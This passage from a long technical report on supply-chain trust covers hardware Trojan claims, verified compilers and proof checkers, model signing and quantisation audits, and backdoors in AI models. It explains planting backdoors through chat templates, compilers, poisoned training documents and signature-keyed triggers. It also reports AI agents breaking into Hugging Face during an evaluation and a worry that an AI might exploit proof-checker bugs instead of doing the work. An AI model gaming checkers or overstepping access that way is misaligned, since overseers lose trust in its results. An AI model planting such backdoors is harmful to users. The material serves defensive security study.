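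This works because a radiation measurement needs little computing. The 6502 would be far too slow to run a language model. At most, it could do a small, critical task beside a modern chip, such as comparing hashes. Another way to avoid trusting the modern chip is to check its answers with a cryptographic proof.

### The Supermicro allegations

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. According to the article, the chips gave attackers a way into the servers, which had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 people, most of them anonymous.

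Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report of malicious hardware on Supermicro boards in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An investigation firm hired by Supermicro tested current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article with further sources in 2021. Supermicro rejected that article too.

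The security researcher Trammell Hudson showed in December 2018 that a small part on a server board could alter the management controller's firmware as the controller read it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and adding implants.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards that Bloomberg described. Their absence is stronger evidence than it would be for a dopant Trojan, because an extra part on a circuit board is visible, and thousands of people had access to Supermicro's servers and a strong motive to look. An intelligence agency could be holding the evidence in secret. Bloomberg's specific claim remains unproven on the public evidence, and the failure to find a single board counts against an operation as wide as the one reported.

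### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. It also said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

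NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contain no kill switches either, and that building them in would help hackers and hostile states.

The regulator did not publish a technical finding. A proposed American law shows that some politicians wanted tracking, which is a reason for China to ask but not evidence about a chip already on sale. NVIDIA's denial is also hard for an outsider to confirm, because the company keeps its layouts secret and an inspector with perfect pictures of an H20 would have nothing to compare them with. A shutdown function could also be in the firmware, which NVIDIA signs and can replace after the sale.

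In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had developed optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. The following month, the US government opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200 to China, and Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the first purchases. The approval doesn't settle the question about the H20, because China was also weighing its need for computing power against its wish to promote its own chips.

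## Machine-checked proofs of compilers, kernels and processors

A correctness proof is a mathematical argument that a program or circuit behaves only in ways that a written specification allows, as long as stated assumptions hold. Because the specification is separate from the design, a proof can reveal a flaw shared by a chip and its layout, or by a program and its source code, that comparing the two would miss.

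A proof covers every input, not just the ones somebody tests. A backdoor with a rare trigger can escape testing, but code containing it can't be proved correct unless the specification allows what the backdoor does or one of the proof's assumptions is false. Proofs about real software run to tens of thousands of lines, too many for people to check reliably. Researchers therefore write them in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

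### The compiler theorem

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof of this kind. It translates a large subset of C into assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's behaviour as the record of its inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for instance by reading past the end of an array. He writes S ⇓ B for "program S can run with behaviour B". A program is safe if it can never go wrong. If the compiler turns source program S into compiled program C, then:

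S is safe ⟹ for every behaviour B, (C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

In words, if the source code can't go wrong, the compiled program does only what the source code allows. The inner arrow points only one way because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression.

Thompson's compiler violates this theorem, because the compiled login program accepts a password that its source code would reject.

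Even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, because it applies only when compilation succeeds. The theorem also gives no guarantee for unsafe source code, so an attacker who can insert a memory error into the source may still get an exploitable vulnerability in the binary.

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes. For each pass, the proof shows that every step of the original program corresponds to steps of the translated program with the same inputs and outputs. By induction, whole runs also correspond, and chaining these results across the passes connects the source code to the assembly code. The compiler and its proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Coq, about three quarters of which are the proof.

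One compiler pass decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register. The method for finding a good assignment is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unproved. Instead, a small verified program checks each assignment, and compilation stops if the check fails. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and most of the later work on verified systems relies on that difference.

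Leroy lists what a user of CompCert still has to trust:

- the formal descriptions of C and of PowerPC assembly
- the unverified parts, which are the C parser, the assembler and the linker
- the tools that turned CompCert itself into a binary, including an ordinary compiler for the language Caml
- Coq

The third item makes a trusting-trust attack possible. A backdoored Caml compiler could insert malicious code into CompCert's binary, and the theorem would still be true because it is about CompCert's source.

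### Where testers found bugs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with their tool Csmith, which generates random C programs that have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

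They found six such bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the C source. One made a comparison give 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert sometimes wrote a number that was too large and the assembler rejected it. Both kinds of bug were in parts that Leroy had listed as trusted.

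The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified passes after about six years of processor time. CompCert's developers extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the reports. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors. According to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, later tests found cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error, which the theorem permits.

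This is strong evidence that the proof prevents accidental errors. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the tests are weaker evidence for programs that use them.

### Matching a kernel's binary to its source

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that keeps programs apart and controls what each may access. An earlier project had proved that its C code, about 9,500 lines, follows an abstract specification. That proof takes more than 200,000 lines, over 20 for each line of code, and it depended on GCC translating the C code correctly.

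CompCert was not a good substitute for GCC. Its proof uses a different logic and a slightly different interpretation of C, which matters because operating systems break the C standard on purpose in places. It also produces slower code, as slides by the Colias Group (2025) point out. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, therefore kept GCC unmodified and checked what it produced:

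1. They converted the C code, as the earlier proof interprets it, into a graph of simple operations.
2. They converted the binary's 11,736 instructions into the same kind of graph, using a detailed formal model of the ARM processor.
3. Automatic solvers then tried to prove, one function at a time, that the binary does only what the C code allows.

At GCC's first optimisation level, the solvers succeeded for 234 of 260 functions, and the tool skipped the other 26, mostly because they control hardware directly and the original proof had left them out too. The proofs took 59 minutes. At the next level, where GCC rearranges code more freely, the tool proved only 145 of 225 functions. Staying at the first level makes system calls 15–20% slower.

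For the functions it covers, this method removes GCC from the trusted computing base. If GCC had added a backdoor to one of them, the proof for that function would have failed. Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler and an exact rebuild to show something similar. But a failed proof isn't evidence of tampering. At the higher level, 18 proofs failed, mostly because the tool couldn't match up loops that GCC had restructured.

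*What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists the remaining assumptions. One is that only the processor writes to memory. Many devices can also write to memory directly, and a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need proofs as well. GPUs are among these devices, and NVIDIA's driver is almost 150 times as long as seL4's C code.

### A verified compiler on a verified processor

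CakeML, a compiler for a language related to Caml, avoids the gap that CompCert's own binary leaves. Its developers defined the compiler inside a proof assistant, HOL, and produce its binary by running the compiler there on its own source code. HOL carries out the translation as a chain of logical steps, ending with a theorem that these exact bytes are the correct output. Together with the general compiler theorem, this gives a proof about the binary itself.

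No earlier compiler translates the CakeML compiler, so it cannot inherit a backdoor from one. An attacker would instead have to subvert HOL, which another compiler built.

In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues extended the proof down to a circuit. They designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that its description in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, carries out its instructions correctly. They then combined this proof with the CakeML theorem.

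One of their examples is a program that counts words. The combined theorem is that if memory contains the program and a text of up to about 5 MB, and the components around the processor behave as described, the circuit will eventually halt, having printed the right count. If the program runs out of memory, it may stop early, but whatever it has printed will be the beginning of the right output. The team proved the same kind of theorem for the CakeML compiler running on Silver.

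They also ran everything on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can configure after manufacture. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours, compared with two or three seconds on an Intel processor.

The work exposed a mistake in CakeML's earlier theorem. One of its assumptions, about how the program's data lay in memory, contradicted itself. A theorem of the form "if this holds, the program is correct" is automatically true when the condition can never hold, so the proof checker had correctly accepted the theorem even though it could never apply to a real program. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it until the team tried to prove that a real machine met the assumptions.

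| System | What the proof covers | What remains to be trusted, besides the proof tools |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, as Leroy first described it | Most of C to PowerPC assembly | Formal descriptions of both languages; parser, assembler and linker; the tools that built CompCert |
| seL4 | The kernel's C code and, on some processors, its binary | About 340 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code; the hardware and its caches; devices that write to memory. The proof that secrets don't leak also ignores timing |
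| CakeML on ordinary processors | Source code to machine code | The operating system that loads the program; the formal description of the processor; the chip |
| CakeML on Silver | Source code to a Verilog circuit | The tool that turns Verilog into an FPGA configuration; the FPGA and its memory; connecting circuits; a script that loads the program |

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These programs keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

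| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | An ill-timed signal from the operating system could make the tool pass incorrect programs |
| Interface between verified code and the rest of the system | 11 | A client of Verdi could hide an extra command inside a request |

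The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers found many reported protocol bugs in mature unverified systems.

Three prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern matches CompCert's. An attacker would look in the same places, and the hidden command in Verdi shows that bugs there can be serious. A defender has much less to search, since the specification, interface and supporting scripts typically totaled a few hundred lines.

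### Checking the proof checker

All these results depend on a program that checks the proofs. Most of a proof assistant doesn't have to be reliable, because it only helps people find proofs, and a small core checks every finished proof. A buggy or malicious search part can waste time, but it can't get an invalid proof past a sound core.

seL4's developers think users should worry more about the assumptions than about the checker. That was reasonable advice for years, but AI models have since become very good at finding bugs in checkers. Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, had a short spike of them in 2026, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner, who develops Lean, had not seen an AI do this without being told to.

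Because the core is small, other people can write their own version from a description of the logic. A public comparison site now lists 36 checkers for Lean. Users export a proof to a plain file and run several checkers on it, hoping that no two share a bug.

Running a proof through two checkers resembles diverse double-compiling, but the checkers only have to agree on "yes", whereas two compilers have to agree on every bit of a file. Two saboteurs working independently could each make a checker accept every proof, and the results would match. Testing the checkers on false proofs would expose this sabotage, but it wouldn't expose a checker that accepts only one chosen false statement. The user's main protection is that a single sound checker is enough to reject a false proof.

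A checker can also have a correctness proof. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, describes two such checkers in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Lean's official checker verified the proof.

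The compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used the tool Aeneas to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two checkers are built with different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

### Seventeen million lines from an untrusted author

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. One person reading 1,000 lines every working day would need about 68 years to read it.

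The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean:

1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the definition.
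2. **The files compile.** Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof, which amounts to a reproducible build.
3. **The files prove that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official checker, con-leche, con-ron and several others accepted it.

The checkers read the exported file, which contains only data, so malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere with them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the exported file's size as 61.6 GB. con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and nanoda, an older checker, took 28 minutes on 80. The statement to be proved is two lines long but relies on Mathlib's definitions.

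Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as part of a wider change in mathematics, where people used to rely on authors they knew and journals they trusted.

However, the checks were not entirely independent of Claude. Claude also wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Anthropic's coding tool to run his checks, as did Rubinstein (2026), whose page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Readers who distrust Claude can give more weight to nanoda and to lean4lean, another checker with different authors, and can repeat the runs from the published files and commands.

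### What AI has made cheaper

Breitner's project gives some idea of how much less effort verified software now takes. He first explained to Claude what he wanted on 30 July 2026 and later abandoned that version because it was too slow. By 15 October, 11 weeks after he started, Lean was shipping con-leche. lean4lean, which also aims at a fully verified checker, has taken several years. According to de Moura, con-leche needs about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official checker to check Mathlib, so verification did not make it slower.

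This is one project, closely supervised by an expert and built on years of earlier theory, so we can't infer from it what verifying an operating system or a GPU driver would now cost. But a sound checker rejects every failed proof, however many an AI produces, so the AI's unreliability adds to the cost without making the finished proof less certain.

A checker can't establish whether the specification matches what people intended. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An AI that writes both the program and the specification could introduce such a flaw by mistake or on purpose, and the proof would still pass. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because experts had settled the statement in advance. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean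 code, and Xena's post noted in November that nobody had systematically applied such tests to that collection.

For much software, the specification is also hard to connect to the code people run. Amazon's cloud division has proved security properties of Cedar, its language for access rules, using a model written in Lean. According to Lean's website, Amazon tests the production code against that model, so the link between the two depends on testing.

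A proof could in principle show that inference software computes exactly the function that a model's weights define. The weights themselves cannot be verified this way, because nobody has written a specification of what a language model should answer.

AI-written proofs also do not verify manufactured chips. The theorem about Silver covers its Verilog code, and would still be true if the FPGA contained a hardware Trojan, because the proof assumes that the FPGA works as described.

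## Signed model weights and the model that actually runs

Model signing lets a user check that a model's weights are the ones the developer released, but the user often runs a different file that somebody else made from the signed weights. Nobody can prove that the weights themselves are correct.

### From the developer to the user's machine

Suppose an employee of the insurance firm wants to run a downloadable model on a laptop. The model typically gets there like this:

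1. The developer publishes the weights on a hub such as Hugging Face, usually as 16-bit numbers. The same folder holds a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a chat template.
2. Somebody else, perhaps a volunteer, quantises the weights, which means converting them to lower-precision numbers. At between four and five bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 GB to less than 5 GB.
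3. The volunteer packs the quantised weights, the tokenizer and the chat template into one file, commonly in a format called GGUF, and uploads it to the hub.
4. The employee downloads the file and opens it with a program such as llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers. On phones and many servers, a compiler also turns the model into instructions for one kind of chip.

The chat template is a short script that arranges a conversation into the single text the model reads. Anyone who alters it can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites two other 2026 papers that demonstrate backdoors of this kind.

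### Model files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that starts another program. Python runs them while loading the file, so a malicious file can steal passwords before anyone uses the model.

A safer format, safetensors, contains only the numbers and a list of their names, types and sizes. It includes no code to run, so the loading program just copies the numbers into memory. A malformed file could still do harm by exploiting a bug in that program.

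Ordinary scripts in a model's folder can be another danger. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list custom layers, converters and loaders among these scripts. They propose that every downloaded model pass a set of checks before an organisation uses it. The checks would reject formats like pickle, scan any scripts, and quarantine a model whose origin nobody can document. The researchers have not yet tested the design, and they note that such checks can't rule out a backdoor in the weights.

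Model hubs are an obvious target. AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

### What a signature on a model covers

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, writes the hashes into a list, and signs the list. The signature therefore covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together, and changing any of them makes verification fail. As with ordinary code signing, the developer can use a long-lived key or one of Sigstore's short-lived ones.

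Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, so the signature can't reveal earlier tampering. The signature also identifies the publisher, who may not have trained the model. Users verify the catalogue's signed models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, with NVIDIA's certificate.

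Users also have to check the signature. NVIDIA's software for serving models automatically compares the downloaded files with known checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step.

The signature no longer matches once somebody fine-tunes or quantises the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that each such change requires new hashes and a new signature. The volunteer in the example can sign the GGUF file, but the OpenSSF format doesn't require a record of how the file was made.

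The format's developers want to add such records. Google (2025) plans to extend model signing to datasets and tamper-proof metadata. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry coalition, proposes signed claims about a model's origin and every later transformation. Users could then stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim, but only if someone can discover that the claim is false.

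An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to cover a model's training data, base model, architecture and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main standards for software bills of materials, now have fields for these. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) reports that few organisations use them yet and that much model documentation consists of developers' own unverified statements.

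Their alternative is a training service that writes the list itself. A developer submits a dataset, a model and settings. The service trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the result. Developers can't run their own code on the service, which makes the record hard to falsify but limits what they can train. The prototype handles only classification and regression models in TensorFlow. Its records stop when training ends, so they don't cover quantisation or anything later.

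### An audit of 198 quantised models

Liu and Tsai investigated whether an outsider could check the quantisation step by repeating it. In slightly simplified notation, they describe the deployed file as

Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other parts; environment)

T is the quantisation process and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe sets how many bits each part of the model gets. The quantiser runs the model on sample text to obtain the calibration data, which records which weights matter most. The other parts are the tokenizer, chat template and descriptive information. The environment includes the version of the quantising program, the compiler that built it, and the type of processor.

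The common GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight in it has a small whole-number code. Multiplying the scale by the code gives approximately the original weight. With a scale of 0.03, for example, a weight of 0.20 gets the code 7 and becomes 0.21. In most of these formats, the program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that causes the least error, counting errors in more important weights more heavily. If two scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program keeps, and so change the codes throughout the block.

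Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough to re-derive Q under the researchers' protocol, which requires a record of every input, including the environment.

This result is partly due to the file format, because GGUF has no field for the environment. The other inputs were often available. For 148 of the repositories, the researchers could find both full-precision weights and any calibration data, although for some fine-tuned models the weights they counted belonged to the parent model. The descriptions of 19 models named the version of llama.cpp that made the file, but none named the compiler or the processor.

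### Two missing settings

Files with a score of zero may still be reproducible. The researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. They matched one file using only the descriptions. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on x86 processors, and five matched on ARM.

One missing setting was the exact quantisation recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" names a standard mixture of precisions, but the publisher had kept some parts of the models at higher precision than the standard. The researchers could read the real recipe from the published file. All 23 quantised versions of the smallest model matched when they used that recipe, and none matched with the standard one.

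The other setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A computer that keeps only three digits can get two answers for 1.23 × 1.23 + 0.004. The product is 1.5129. If the computer rounds this to 1.51 before adding, the sum is 1.514, which rounds to 1.51. If it rounds only after adding, the sum is 1.5169, which rounds to 1.52. A compiler may choose either method. In the researchers' main test, the standard ARM build rounded once and the standard x86 build rounded twice, and three of the four formats they tried gave different results on the two machines.

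Telling the compiler to always round twice made all four formats identical. This setting changed a standard measure of the model's quality by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from no change. An outside programmer proposed it to llama.cpp's developers in July 2026, but they had not adopted it by September.

The one file that never matched came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose compiled instructions depend on the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds and didn't find the one the publisher used. The two additional failures on ARM were harmless, because those files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros.

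When the researchers recomputed one model's calibration data from the same sample text, none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about one part in 18,000, but using the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself, not just a link to the sample text.

The rebuilding trial was small and used only one publisher's files, so its success rate may not hold for other publishers. It does show that publishers could make new files checkable with little extra effort, by using the rounding setting and recording the recipe and the software version. Someone willing to guess the environment could already verify at least three of the 198.

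### Why a signature on the quantised file is not enough

If the volunteer signs Q, the employee can confirm who made the file, but a dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor while quantising and sign the result. That signature and the developer's signature on W would both be valid without showing that T produces Q from W. To check that, somebody has to run T on W again and compare the hashes, much as Debian's rebuilders do with source code and packages.

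The comparison has to be exact. Liu and Tsai also tested whether statistics could distinguish tampering from ordinary rounding differences. If the checker didn't know the environment, an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights undetected, or roughly two million weights in a model of 1.5 billion. A few well-chosen changes were even harder to detect. They made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three statistical tests missed them. Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would probably miss such a small change too.

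One recommendation is that whoever quantises a model sign a list of everything that went into it: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the hash of the calibration file, the other parts and the environment. Others would then independently repeat the work and publish their results in a public log, which most users could rely on instead of rebuilding the model themselves.

Even an exact match would not show that Q is harmless. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper, describes weights that behave well at full precision but badly once someone quantises them to GGUF. The volunteer has done nothing wrong in that case, so a rebuild matches. A user who tested only W would miss the problem, which appears only in Q.

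### A backdoor that appears after compilation

Compilation can have the same effect. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied official, unmodified versions of three deep-learning compilers: PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime.

These compilers merge and reorder calculations to save time. This would not change the results in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they calculate. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. In ordinary models, the researchers found differences of less than one part in a million, which never changed a model's answer on 100 random test pictures.

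An attacker who trains the model can exploit such a difference. Chen and colleagues produced image classifiers in which a small patch in the corner of a picture had no effect before compilation. Four established backdoor detectors scored these models about the same as clean ones. After compilation, the patch produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 96% of the time, and every time in most settings. On pictures without the patch, the compiled and original models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing them on ordinary pictures would have revealed nothing suspicious.

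In another experiment, a model's backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but no better than chance with five other combinations of compiler and processor. Someone who tested the model on one of those five before deploying it on the first would have missed the backdoor.

The researchers tried the attack on six image models and two types of hardware, and it also worked on two small language models that classify text. They did not test a model that writes text, so the threat to chatbots is plausible but unproven. In the three models they trained further, the backdoor weakened but remained.

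They also compiled 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, none of which were known to have been tampered with. In 31 of them, they found patterns that changed the model's answer after compilation in at least 80% of trials. This is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers had to search for pictures on which the model was almost undecided between two answers, and the patterns covered large parts of a picture. Such patterns are accidents rather than backdoors in the usual sense, but they show that a compiled model can give different answers from the one people tested.

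### A malicious compiler, and Thompson's case

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) examined the opposite case, in which the model is clean and the compiler is malicious. They altered a copy of TVM so that it added code to every model it compiled. This code looks for a hidden pattern in the input and, when it finds one, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The attack worked every time in their tests and didn't reduce accuracy on normal inputs.

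Inspecting the training data or the weights can't reveal this backdoor, because it doesn't exist until compilation. Testing the compiled model is also unlikely to trigger it, because the text trigger didn't occur once in Wikipedia and the image trigger was about as hard to guess as a 300-bit password. The compiled program does contain the extra code, but in one example this was about 600 lines in a function of 12,000, and an attacker could disguise it. A signature would only show that the model came from someone with the right key, who might have used the malicious compiler without knowing it was malicious.

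Clifford and colleagues begin their paper with Thompson's lecture. Their attack, ImpNet, closely resembles the part of Thompson's attack that altered the login program, because in both a compiler adds something that its input doesn't contain. ImpNet has no equivalent of the part that copied itself into new compilers, so a clean copy of TVM is enough to remove it. But TVM is itself compiled, and a backdoored C++ compiler could in principle insert ImpNet into a TVM whose source code is clean.

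The attack by Chen and colleagues is further from Thompson's, because there the compiler does only what its makers intended:

| Attack | What the attacker changed | What looks clean | What happens if the user recompiles with a clean copy of the same compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, 1984 | The compiler's binary | The source code of the compiler and of login | The backdoor disappears |
| ImpNet, 2022 | The deep-learning compiler | The model's weights | The backdoor disappears |
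| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | The model's weights | The compiler, and the model before compilation | The backdoor comes back |

Diverse double-compiling or a full-source bootstrap could therefore help against ImpNet, but not against the attack in the last row. A compiler that reproduced the original calculation bit for bit would stop that attack, but it would have to give up many of the changes that make compiled models fast. Chen and colleagues note that current methods for proving such compilers correct check for logical errors and can't yet handle rounding.

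### Testing and signing the model that runs

These cases all support testing and signing the version that will run. For the employee's laptop, that is the GGUF file with its chat template, opened in the version of llama.cpp that the firm uses. For a server, it is the compiled model on the same type of chip, with the same serving software and settings, as in production. The signed record should also contain the hash of the developer's weights and everything needed to repeat the steps from those weights to the final file, so that outsiders can check where the file came from.

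This is more work than testing the released weights once, because every new compiler version or type of chip needs another round of tests. The extra tests are worthwhile even without an attacker. Tests on GPUs could not have found Anthropic's XLA bug of 2025, which arose only on TPUs. Some compilers also run when the model starts, so there is no compiled file to sign in advance. The operator can then sign the weights, the compiler and its settings, and run the tests on a machine set up in the same way.

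Some tests are also harder to run on a compiled model. Compilers often remove the functions that calculate how a change in the input would affect the output, which some backdoor detectors need. A tester may then have to rely on inputs and outputs alone, which is a poor way to look for a trigger like ImpNet's.

Finally, the machine has to load the version that passed the tests. Programs usually check a model's hash on the main processor and then copy the weights to the GPU, which leaves a moment when somebody could swap them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. Hashing a model of 1.6 billion weights on an ordinary processor can take 26 seconds, and today's models are often hundreds of times larger. Sentry's method was up to 269 times faster than the usual method. It still relies on the user's own system to run the check properly, so a customer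 who rents the server would also need remote attestation.

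## Hidden behaviour in trained weights

Even if the model on the server is exactly the one its developer trained, its weights may contain a backdoor. Either the developer or someone who wrote a few of the training documents could have put it there.

An inspector can disassemble and read a suspicious binary because each machine instruction has a documented meaning. A model weight is a number that scales one signal inside the model, with no documented meaning of its own. A single behaviour typically depends on a great many weights that also affect other behaviours.

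A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training code together with its training data. The code describes how to adjust the weights until the model predicts the data well, but it contains no rules for answering questions. The data is too long to read. A fairly small model with 13 billion weights may train on 260 billion tokens, which would take one person about 6,500 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Even reading it all wouldn't be enough to predict the model's behaviour, because no rules connect a set of documents to the behaviour of a model trained on them in the way that a programming language's definition determines what a program does. People therefore have to run the model to find out how it behaves.

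### How few documents a backdoor takes

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text to poison a model, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

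Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

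The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

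The study leaves open whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test complicated behaviours, such as an agent acting maliciously only in certain situations. They expect attacks to become easier as models grow, but the leading models are far larger than any they trained.

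### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer, who controls the weights as well as the data, can sometimes plant an undetectable backdoor. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

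If the bank has only black-box access, meaning it can submit applications and read the decisions, the company can backdoor any classifier. The company adds a part that treats some of the application as a digital signature on the rest and reverses the decision when the signature is valid. Finding an application that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, the hard-to-reverse calculations behind every signature scheme. A bank that has the weights might notice the undisguised added part, but it still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

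White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the bank can examine every weight and still learn nothing. The researchers proved it for two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. One kind, called random Fourier features, classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

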